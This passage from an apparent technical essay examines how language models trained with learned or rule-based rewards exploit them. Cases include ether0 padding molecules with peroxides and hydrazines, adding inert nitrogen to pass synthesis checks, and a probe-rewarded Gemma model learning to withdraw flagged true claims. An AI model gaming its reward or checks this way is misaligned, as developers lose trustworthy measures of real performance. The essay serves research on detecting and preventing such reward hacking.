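Language models can exploit chemical scores in the same way. In *Training a Scientific Reasoning Model for Chemistry*, Narayanan, Bou and colleagues (2025) describe ether0, a 24-billion-parameter model from the research organization FutureHouse. They trained it on about 640,000 problems, most of which require it to write a molecule.

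A program could check many of the answers exactly, for example by counting atoms. Two tasks relied on learned predictors. In one, ether0 had to raise or lower a molecule's solubility, and a predictor called KDESol estimated the change. In the other, it had to propose a one-step synthesis, and a model called Molecular Transformer predicted what the reactants would produce. For properties such as toxicity and scent, the researchers had no predictor they considered accurate enough, so they used multiple-choice questions with measured answers. These leave the model no predictor to exploit, but they need laboratory data and made up only about 2.5% of the collection.

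Exact checks left loopholes because they covered so little. In the announcement of *ether0*, Narayanan, Braza and colleagues (2025) give the example of asking for a molecule with the formula C27H37N3O4. The formula belongs to a real compound, but the verifier checks only whether the answer has the right atoms and looks plausible. Plausibility was difficult to judge. The researchers tried handwritten rules, learned models and a formula for drug-likeness, and all were open to reward hacking. Exploits included adding peroxides, which contain two oxygen atoms bonded together, to reach the required number of oxygens, and adding hydrazines, which contain two nitrogen atoms bonded together, to increase solubility.

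The researchers solved this with a database lookup. They collected molecules with evidence that someone had made them, such as a laboratory test result, and broke them into rings and small groups. Each group was an atom and everything within two bonds of it. A new molecule passed only if all of its rings and groups appeared in the collected molecules. The researchers stored the pieces in a Bloom filter, a compact data structure that never misses a stored item but occasionally reports a match for one that wasn't stored.

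This check rejects every molecule with a new ring, even sensible ones, but it still has gaps because it tests only small pieces of each molecule. A chain of thirty carbon atoms consists of the same local groups as a chain of ten, so it passes if the shorter one does. ether0's molecules also contained too many nitro groups, which are common in real compounds but undesirable in drugs.

For the last 50 of the 434 steps in the final training phase, the researchers therefore gave a bonus to correct answers without any of several listed features, including nitro groups, long carbon chains, peroxides and hydrazines. Peroxides and hydrazines were presumably listed because some real compounds contain them and their pieces can pass the lookup.

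The model also exploited the synthesis task. It began adding nitrogen gas to its reactions, according to the notes to Latent Space's *Automating Science*, a podcast interview with ether0's co-author Andrew White. Nitrogen can be bought but took no part in the reactions, so adding it probably satisfied a rule about purchasable ingredients. The model then used simple acid–base chemistry to move a single atom. White eventually built what the notes call a "ridiculous catalog" of purchasable compounds. In the published version, every reactant must appear in such a catalog.

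The verifier can use the catalog to confirm that the ingredients are for sale, but it relies on Molecular Transformer to predict whether they produce the target. On ether0's own test of reaction prediction, the published version of Molecular Transformer was right 64.1% of the time, while ether0 reached 70%. The verifier for the synthesis task therefore relied on a model that was worse at predicting reactions than the generator it was checking. The synthesis problems may be easier than those in the test, because the researchers built their targets from standard reactions.

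Most of Molecular Transformer's mistakes probably cause false rejections, since a wrongly predicted product will rarely match the target. But a generator that tries many reactions can find the exceptions, and each one earns a full reward. The solubility task has a similar weakness, and a control predictor would help show how much of ether0's improvement reflects real solubility rather than KDESol's errors.

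### Rewards from formulas

Rewards computed without a learned predictor avoid the problem of scarce training data. In *Adopting Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards for Molecular Generation*, Ouyang, Lan and Lin (2026) trained a language model with scores from RDKit, a standard chemistry program. They describe these rewards as more consistent and objective than those from a learned model. RDKit always gives the same molecule the same score, but that score may be a poor measure of what a chemist wants.

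One of their rewards is

penalized logP = logP − synthetic difficulty − number of rings with more than six atoms.

LogP measures how strongly a molecule prefers an oily liquid to water, with each unit representing a factor of ten. RDKit estimates it by adding a fixed contribution for each atom. Adding a carbon and its two hydrogens to a plain chain raises the estimate by about 0.39, so ten more carbons add almost 4. Lengthening the chain barely lowers the score through its other two terms. A generator can therefore keep raising its score by making longer, greasier molecules that are useless as drugs.

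Ouyang and colleagues acknowledge that maximizing these scores alone may be of limited use. They also train the model to reach a logP within a given range, which removes the incentive to keep making the molecule oilier. In another task, the new molecule must stay similar to a given one. These limits make the task more realistic, but the reward still shows only that a structure satisfies the formulas, not that the molecule binds to a protein, is safe or can be made.

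Drug-likeness scores have the same limitation. Ouyang and colleagues use a common one, QED, as a reward. It combines several simple properties. Narayanan and colleagues name QED among the checks that proved vulnerable when they tried to keep ether0's molecules plausible.

### Quantum chemistry during training

Another option, which takes more computation, is to calculate the property from physics. *Quantum Chemistry Driven Molecular Inverse Design with Data-free Reinforcement Learning* (Calcagno, Serfilippi and colleagues, 2025) describes PROTEUS, a system that does this during training. PROTEUS attaches groups of atoms to a small molecule, styrene, and tries to make one arrangement around a double bond much more stable than the other. The reward depends on the calculated energy difference, plus a bonus for chemical variety.

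For each new candidate, the program estimates a three-dimensional shape, searches for more stable ones, and calculates the energy of the best shape with a more accurate method. If bonds break or form during these steps, the molecule gets no reward. An unstable structure may rearrange as the program looks for its lowest energy, so the calculation can catch unstable molecules, which a formula for logP cannot do.

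The researchers tested PROTEUS on a problem small enough to solve completely. They calculated the energies of all 1,628 valid pairs, so they knew which was best. PROTEUS found it after trying an average of 445 different valid molecules, compared with 814 for a random search. The saving in this test was about 45%, though Calcagno and colleagues call the results "outstanding".

The ranking and the reward came from the same calculations, so the test shows that PROTEUS can find the highest score but doesn't check whether the energies are correct. In a larger space, it found a molecule with an energy difference of 8.21 kilocalories per mole, compared with 8.15 for the best in the smaller space. That improvement is well within the usual error of such calculations.

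Quantum chemistry does not need examples of similar compounds, so unfamiliar molecules are less of a problem for it than for a property predictor. But its methods are approximate, and they usually describe an idealized system. In the *Automating Science* notes, White argues that real catalysts, with their defects and impurities, are too complicated for the most common method. PROTEUS's reward can support a claim about the energy of an isolated molecule, but not one about how to make the molecule or whether it would be useful.

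### Staying close to known compounds

If a predictor is reliable only near its training data, one defense is to keep the generator there. Chemists often measure the similarity of two molecules with the Tanimoto coefficient:

similarity = features found in both / features found in either.

If one molecule has 40 features, another has 50 and they share 30, the similarity is 30/60 = 0.5. A developer can reward only molecules that are similar enough to at least one training compound.

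*Multi-Objective Molecule Generation using Interpretable Substructures* (2020) describes another way, RationaleRL, which builds new molecules starting from pieces of active compounds in the predictors' training data. The table shows how far its molecules were from known active compounds, compared with those of REINVENT, a generator that builds molecules from scratch. The measure compares whole sets of molecules, and a lower number means the sets are more alike.

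| Protein targeted | REINVENT | RationaleRL |
|---|---|---|
| GSK3β | 28.63 | 6.88 |
| JNK3 | 25.16 | 9.68 |
| Both at once | 36.75 | 25.52 |

The distance fell by 76% for GSK3β but only by 31% when a molecule had to act on both proteins, probably because few known compounds do both and the generator has to combine pieces in unfamiliar ways. The distance does not directly measure activity. A smaller distance only makes it more plausible that the predictors' scores are informative.

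Requiring several predictors to be reliable at once quickly narrows the search. If three predictors are each reliable for 20% of candidate molecules, independently of one another, all three are reliable for only 0.8%. A looser similarity limit admits more candidates, but it also makes it easier for the generator to produce molecules that the predictors score wrongly.

A strict limit has the opposite drawback, since the generator can earn its reward with trivial changes. Renz and colleagues used AddCarbon, a program that just inserts one carbon atom into a known molecule, to show how easily this can happen. On a standard set of tests for generators, where 1 is a perfect score, it scored 1.000 for novelty and 0.871 for resemblance to real compounds. Only one of the trained generators in the comparison did better on resemblance.

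### Averaging several predictors

Another defense is to reward the average of several predictors, known as an ensemble, so that a mistake by one has less effect. If each of *k* predictors has errors with standard deviation σ, and the errors of any two have correlation φ, the standard deviation of the average is

σ × √(φ + (1 − φ)/k).

In the earlier example, the best-looking of 1,000 molecules scored 0.62 although its true score was 0.3. Averaging ten predictors with independent errors would lower the 0.62 to about 0.40. If the errors had a correlation of 0.5, the average would still be 0.54, and adding more predictors would never bring it below 0.53. Correlated errors also limited Kohli's panel of nine judges to about two effective votes.

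Random forests are already ensembles of trees, yet their scores still exceeded those of the controls. The larger part of the gap appeared when the control was trained on different molecules, so training more forests on the same molecules would probably do little to reduce that part. Giving each predictor its own data would make the errors more independent, but data are scarce. Dividing the 40 active EGFR molecules among four predictors would leave each with ten.

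Researchers must also choose whether to use a predictor to improve the reward or to test the result. Once a control score becomes part of the reward, the generator optimizes for it, so it is no longer an independent control. Renz and colleagues suggest leaving the control out of the reward and stopping the search when the control score stops rising. Langevin and colleagues object that this requires holding back a large part of the data, which weakens the predictor that guides the search.

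### Laboratory tests

A laboratory test does not rely on any of these models, so it can show how many of the highly rated molecules work. For example, tests might show that 10% of the designs a predictor accepted bind to their target.

A 10% success rate among accepted designs would be useful to someone looking for a molecule that binds. If the successes are independent, testing 20 designs gives an 88% chance of finding at least one that works. A predictor with that success rate would make a poor training reward, because nine out of ten rewards would go to failures.

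Laboratories cannot test every answer produced in training on the scale of ether0. In the final phase of training, the model wrote 4 answers to each of 768 problems at each of 434 steps, or about 1.3 million answers in four days. Laboratory tests are more practical for checking a small sample, deciding when to stop a search or supplying new data for the predictor. New data are most valuable for molecules that the predictor rates highly, because a generator is most likely to have found the predictor's errors there.

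Laboratory results can be wrong too. Langevin and colleagues list compounds that are labeled active in the DRD2 data although their activity is questionable. The ALDH1 data come from a database whose curators tried to remove such false positives. A compound can test positive by interfering with the measurement instead of acting on the protein. Repeating the same test would probably repeat that error, but a test that detects binding in a different way would be more likely to reveal it.

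## Replacing a tool-using verifier with a cheap learned one

A property predictor stands in for laboratory tests that would take too long during training. Developers of language models can replace web searches in much the same way, using a method called distillation. A tool-using verifier, the teacher, checks a sample of claims. A cheaper model, the student, learns to reproduce the teacher's verdicts and then supplies the reward. This saves much time and money, but the student often doesn't receive the pages on which the teacher based its verdicts.

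### What searching for every claim costs

Checking one long answer can take dozens of searches. In *Knowledge-Level Consistency Reinforcement Learning*, Li, Wang and colleagues (2025) timed several rewards on 50 answers. FActScore averaged 52 searches and 198 seconds per answer, and VeriScore averaged 33 searches and 235 seconds. Their own reward, which uses distilled models, took 57 seconds and no searches. Running the steps in parallel cut the times to about 11 seconds for the search-based methods and 2 seconds for the distilled one.

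Computing the rewards for one training step took 1,056 seconds with FActScore and 127 seconds with the distilled reward. Preparing the distilled reward took 20 hours, so it saves time overall only after about 78 steps.

In *Features as Rewards* (2026), Prasad, Watts and colleagues at Goodfire, a company that studies the internal workings of AI models, estimated the cost of grading 32,768 responses per step over 300 steps of their training run. At $35 per thousand requests, search fees alone for Gemini 2.5 Pro would have come to $344,064. The distilled reward cost $3,818, about 90 times less.

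That comparison leaves out the teacher's labels. At the same price, grading the roughly 660,000 responses used to train the reward would cost about $23,000. The teacher also checked about 5 million claims beforehand, twice each and in batches of ten, which would add about $35,000. With both included, the first run would cost about a sixth as much as searching throughout, but later runs could reuse the labels.

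### What a student learns without the evidence

Let *x* be everything the student can see about a claim, and let *y* be the teacher's verdict, 1 if it confirmed the claim and 0 if not. Training with squared loss looks for the scoring function *f* that makes the average of (f(x) − y)² as small as possible. If m(x) is the share of claims looking like *x* that the teacher confirmed, then

average of (f(x) − y)² = average of (f(x) − m(x))² + average of m(x)(1 − m(x)).

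The last term does not depend on *f*, so the student does best by setting f(x) = m(x), the average verdict for claims that look alike to it. Cross-entropy, the more common loss for yes-or-no labels, has the same best solution.

Suppose the teacher checks the birth dates of 100 little-known people and confirms 70. If the student cannot tell the right dates from the wrong ones, it has to give them all the same score *s*, for a total loss of

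70(1 − s)² + 30s².

This is smallest at s = 0.7, so every new birth date of this kind scores 0.7, whether true or false. Checking another 10,000 dates would make the 0.7 more precise but would not help the student separate true dates from false ones.

Researchers have described the same problem in agents that imitate a better-informed teacher. *Bridging the Imitation Gap by Adaptive Insubordination* (2020) gives the example of a corridor with a goal at one end. The teacher knows which end and heads straight for it, but the student can see only a short distance, so over much of the corridor it learns to go left and right equally often. *RAIL* (2026) points out that some imitation error is unavoidable whenever two situations look identical to the student but require different actions.

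Birth dates are a clear case because a model can't work them out from any pattern. *Why Language Models Hallucinate* (2025) uses them as its example of arbitrary facts, and notes that models seldom get the often-mentioned ones wrong, such as Einstein's birthday. A student built on a language model will therefore recognize a wrong date for Einstein, but it will be judging such claims from memory, as a verifier without tools does.

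For the same reason, the student can also accept a false belief that it shares with the generator. Suppose the student is equally confident in 100 claims, and the teacher's searches lead it to confirm 95 and reject the five that are false. The student cannot tell those five from the others without searching, so it learns to score all 100 at 0.95.

In training, two answers that differ only in a birth date get the same reward, so the generator doesn't learn to prefer the right date. It can raise its reward by replacing a birth date that scores 0.7 with an occupation that scores 0.95, so training favors the kinds of claim that the teacher usually confirmed, which may include vague ones.

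Some evidence suggests that learned detectors take such shortcuts. *Quantifying Genuine Awareness in Hallucination Prediction Beyond Question-Side Shortcuts* (2025) describes how a detector can predict errors from the question alone. For instance, if a model often gets history questions wrong, a detector can roughly predict its errors by recognizing which questions are about history.

### Students that still receive the evidence

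The averaging problem largely disappears if the student reads the relevant page along with the claim, because a true date and a false one no longer look alike. For example, MiniCheck, a small checker from 2024, judges whether a given document supports a claim.

A student that judges from memory can make mistakes even about facts it has learned. In *Understanding Why Language Models Hallucinate*, Hu, Tong and colleagues (2026) gave language models a description that fitted two similar scientists, along with a fact that ruled one out, and asked which scientist was meant. Without web access, the models chose wrongly in 2.5% to 37.2% of cases, depending on the model and its reasoning setting. In many of these cases, the model answered correctly when asked about the relevant facts separately. The models were answering questions rather than checking claims, but a student built on one of them may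 have the same weakness.

A learned verifier that still relies on retrieved evidence saves a limited amount of time, because the retrieval still has to run. *VeriFastScore* (2025) trains a model to do VeriScore's extraction and checking. This cut the time for those steps from 83.0 to 9.5 seconds per answer, but retrieval time fell only from 21.4 to 13.5 seconds and now makes up more than half of the total.

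Developers can run fewer searches by searching once per question instead of once per answer. The Binary RAR reward in *Train for Truth, Keep the Skills* does this by scoring answers against saved pages. A typical run scores 128 answers at each of 2,000 steps, or 256,000 in total, without any live searches.

Ma, Xu and colleagues (2025), in *An Efficient Rubric-Based Generative Verifier for Search-Augmented LLMs*, also do the searching before training. For each question, a language model searches a collection of web pages, rewriting its query based on the results until it finds nothing new. It then extracts short factual statements that a good answer should contain. A student model with 4 billion parameters, trained on labels from Gemini 2.5 Flash, only has to decide whether each paragraph of an answer supports these statements. The researchers report that it performs about as well as a verifier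 with more than 200 billion parameters.

This student never has to recall whether a listed statement is true, because the search has already established that as well as it can. But the reward is the weighted share of listed statements that the answer contains, so a false claim about anything else doesn't reduce the generator's reward.

Zhang, Fu and colleagues (2026), in *AgentV-RL*, distilled a checking procedure that uses Python into a 4-billion-parameter student that can still run it. One role in the procedure follows a mathematical solution from start to finish, and the other works backward from the answer to check that it meets the problem's conditions. Both roles can use Python. A language model played both to produce examples, and the researchers kept only those whose verdict matched the known answer. They trained the student on 15,000 of these examples, then used reinforcement learning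 on 50,000 more samples, with a reward for correct verdicts.

In a test on the MATH500 collection, the student picked the best of 128 solutions to each problem. Its choice was correct 79.0% of the time, compared with 72.4% for a similar Qwen model that reasons without tools and 55.4% for a 70-billion-parameter model that only outputs a score. The comparison with the Qwen model is more informative, but the gain there comes from both the training and the use of Python.

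AgentV-RL avoids two weaknesses of ordinary distillation, since the student can still calculate and does not learn the teacher's wrong verdicts. But it needs problems with known answers, and most claims in a biography do not have them. The student also makes as many tool calls as the procedure requires, which is affordable with Python but much less so with paid web searches.

### Probes trained on search-checked claims

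The learned verifiers that need the least compute are probes. A probe is a small classifier that predicts something from a language model's internal activations, the numbers the model computes while processing text. If these activations already reflect the model's confidence in a name or date, a probe can detect that with almost no extra compute.

In *Real-Time Detection of Hallucinated Entities in Long-Form Generation*, Obeso, Arditi and colleagues (2025) trained probes to detect invented names, dates, citations and similar details. Claude 4 Sonnet supplied the labels by searching the web for each detail. A human annotator agreed with 84% of 50 sampled labels. In a second test, the researchers inserted false details into paraphrased Wikipedia passages. Claude caught 80.6% of the false details but also flagged 15.8% of the unchanged ones.

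Averaging helps here because it smooths out the teacher's random mistakes. With these error rates, Claude would flag 35% of the details in a category where 30% are false, and 19% in a category where 5% are false. A student trained on the labels would still rank the two categories correctly. But the teacher's mistakes are probably not random. The researchers treated details with insufficient evidence as hallucinated, so a probe can learn to flag true details because they are obscure.

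The simplest probe multiplies each activation by a learned weight, adds up the results and converts the sum into a probability. On long answers by Llama-3.3-70B, its AUC was 0.87, meaning that it rated a randomly chosen false detail as more suspicious than a randomly chosen true one 87% of the time. Guessing would give an AUC of 0.5. A version that also adjusts the language model slightly reached 0.90, compared with 0.71 for a method that measures how much the meaning varies across repeated answers. The adjusted version catches 72% of false details at a threshold that wrongly flags 10% of true ones.

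A high AUC does not show that a detector can tell true claims from false ones of the same kind. Suppose half of all claims are about birth dates and half are about occupations, and that 50% of the birth date claims and 10% of the occupation claims are false. A detector that only recognizes which kind a claim is, and rates birth dates as more suspicious, has an AUC of 0.74.

Several of Obeso and colleagues' results suggest that the probes rely on information already in the model. Probes trained only on factual details also detected wrong answers to mathematics problems, with an AUC of 0.86 for the simple Llama-3.3-70B probe. Web searches about names and dates contain no information about algebra, so the probe is probably detecting a more general sign of uncertainty. All the probes also did worse on text by larger models. The researchers suggest that the smaller models lack the information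 needed to recognize some of the larger models' true statements.

The probes worked almost as well on other models' text as on their own model's, with AUCs typically 0.02 to 0.04 apart. This helps a developer who wants one detector for many models. But a gap this small would be expected if the models tend to be uncertain about the same things, and they may then also be confidently wrong about some of the same things.

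### Using the probes as a reward

Prasad and colleagues turned such probes into a reward for Gemma-3-12B. Their teacher, Gemini 2.5 Pro with web search, checked claims in about 77,000 of Gemma's answers and found 23% of the claims unsupported. Gemma then kept, withdrew or corrected each unsupported claim, and Gemini used search to grade the withdrawals and corrections. Only 15% of the corrections fixed the error, while 69% of the withdrawals were appropriate. The researchers trained two reward probes to predict these grades.

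During training, two other probes find suspicious claims in Gemma's answers. Gemma writes 32 responses to each claim, and the reward probes score them. A response that withdraws the claim can receive a reward of at most 0.65, and one that corrects it can receive at most 0.95. The reward probes read the activations of an unchanged copy of the original model, so the model in training can influence them only through the text it writes. Gemma also judges whether each response is readable and specific.

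The paper's main result is 58% fewer hallucinations, but training accounts for only part of this. Only 10 points come from the model making fewer false claims on its own. Another 35 come from inserting corrections while the model is still writing, which reduces false claims in the rest of the answer, and 13 come from the corrections themselves. The untrained model already reduces hallucinations by about 31% with the same probes and its own corrections inserted. The 58% also depends on generating 32 responses to each flagged claim and using the probes to choose one.

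The table shows the effect of training more directly. It gives averages over three runs, with one response per flagged claim and no corrections inserted into the answers.

| | Before training | After training |
|---|---|---|
| Claims per answer | 63.6 | 63.4 |
| False claims per answer | 17.5 | 15.8 |
| Flagged false claims that the model fixed | 4% | 17% |
| Flagged false claims that it properly withdrew | 13% | 36% |
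| Wrongly flagged true claims that it kept | 37% | 0% |

These figures come from checks by the original verifier, Gemini with search. The trained model's corrections improved, and the gains did not come only from making fewer claims. In a blind comparison, Gemini preferred the trained model's answers 50.9% of the time. When the search-trained probes were used to choose among 256 responses by the untrained model, 34% of the flagged false claims were properly fixed or withdrawn, compared with 22% when Gemma graded the responses in words.

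The last row of the table does look like exploitation, although the researchers do not describe it that way. When the probes wrongly flag a true claim, the right response is to keep it, but keeping a claim always earns zero reward, while any readable and specific withdrawal or correction earns at least a little. The model learned this quickly, and the share of true claims it kept fell below 10% within the first 60 of 360 steps.

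The damage is limited because the flags are usually right. On average, the trained model's answers contained about 1.3 wrongly flagged true claims and about 9.6 correctly flagged false ones, and the 58% figure already counts the altered true claims against the method. But the distilled reward treats every flag as correct, whereas a verifier that looked up the original claim could have rewarded the model for keeping it.

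The researchers found no sign that the model had learned to fool the reward probes, but warned that this could change with more training. The evaluation would also miss any error that Gemini's searches introduced into both the labels and the final grades.

### A reward that rose above the accuracy it measured

Li, Wang and colleagues trained a student model to judge claims from their text alone. They split answers from Qwen2.5 models into claims, had a larger Qwen model check each one against Wikipedia, and trained the student on the claims found to be supported or refuted. On a test with equal numbers of supported and refuted claims, the 14-billion-parameter version of the student was right 83% of the time.

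The student's examples left out claims that Wikipedia could not settle. For the 14-billion-parameter model, there were about 115,000 of these and only 26,000 refuted claims, so the student never learned from the largest group of doubtful claims, although it had to score such claims during training.

The student's average score rose from 0.85 to 0.95 as the generator trained. When the researchers checked the generator's claims against retrieved documents, the supported share rose from 44% to 55%, 69% to 70% and 30% to 35% on three collections of prompts, so the reward did help. The gap between the student's scores and these shares overstates the student's errors, because the check counts claims without evidence as unsupported and the prompts were different. Still, a developer who looked only at the reward would have thought the model was far more accurate than it was.

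The full reward also gave credit for matching a checklist of facts that the search had confirmed for each question. With only the student's score as the reward, the supported share on the first collection rose to 72%, but the measure of how much correct information the answers contained fell from 0.66 to 0.37. The checklist counteracted this drop. It works much like Ma and colleagues' list of statements, and it is the part of the reward that keeps the search results.

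### Do expensive judges correct cheap ones?

A common way to save money is a cascade, in which a cheap judge handles the claims it classifies with high confidence and passes the rest to an expensive one. Prasad and colleagues suggest this for their probes. A cascade improves accuracy only if the expensive judge correctly classifies claims that the cheap one gets wrong.

Rao and Callison-Burch (2026) tested this for judges without tools in *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges*. They compared two cheap classifiers, Jev and Perplexity's Decider, with three language models that cost 16 to 357 times as much. All five judged the same 5,003 pairs of a text and a criterion. The texts included chemistry answers, essays and chatbot replies. When Jev was confidently wrong, the language models gave the same wrong verdict 96.0% of the time, compared with the 50.3% expected if their errors were independent.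 For the Decider, the figures were 86.5% and 47.9%.

Cascades therefore gained little accuracy, beating the best single judge by at most 2.7 points even with the best possible thresholds, which a developer could not know in advance. More expensive models from the same companies also made the same errors. Some of the errors may not be real, since many criteria were matters of degree and the judges may have applied them more strictly than the human raters did.

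The paper shows that using a larger model does not necessarily produce independent verdicts. A tool-using verifier has a better chance than a larger model of correcting a small judge, because it can obtain information that neither model has learned. The paper does not test distillation, since it does not present the classifiers as students of the language models.

But a cascade would still send it the wrong claims. Suppose a student gives 100 claims a score of 0.5, 50 of them false, and another 100 claims a score of 0.95, 5 of them false. The cascade looks up the uncertain claims and can catch all 50 errors, but it never checks the other 5 false claims, which are the errors the student and the generator are most likely to share.

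### Relabeling and spot checks

The student's averages describe the claims that the generator made before training. If the generator starts writing about more obscure people, the share of correct birth dates might fall from 70% to 40%, but the student would keep scoring them at 0.7. Property predictors fail in a similar way on unfamiliar molecules. The developer can correct this by occasionally having the tool-using verifier label some of the generator's new claims and retraining the student on them.

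Relabeling would lower the score for such dates to 0.4 and remove the incentive to produce more of them. It would not help the student distinguish true dates from false ones, because the student would still receive no evidence. Relabeling can therefore stop a generator from exploiting a whole category of overrated claims, but it does not help the student detect individual false claims that look like true ones.

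Spot checks by the original verifier are affordable. In Prasad and colleagues' run, checking a random 1% of the 9.8 million graded responses would have cost about $3,400 in search fees. That would have nearly doubled the cost of the reward, but the total would still have been almost 50 times cheaper than checking every response this way. Spot checks can show whether the student's scores are drifting from the teacher's verdicts and also provide labels for retraining.

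Spot checks are most useful on claims that the learned verifier scores highly, since training makes those more common. If the share of these claims that are false rises from its usual 5% to 10%, a sample of 400 will contain about 40 false claims instead of 20, which is usually enough to reveal the change. Rare exploits are harder to find. A sample of 100 answers has a 61% chance of missing an exploit that affects 0.5% of answers, while a sample of 1,000 has less than a 1% chance of missing it.

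A developer can also use the spot checks directly as rewards. If the generator receives the tool-using verifier's verdict on a random 1% of its claims and the student's score on the rest, the verifier will occasionally penalize a confident falsehood. The effect would be weak because the student would still reward the same falsehood the other 99% of the time.
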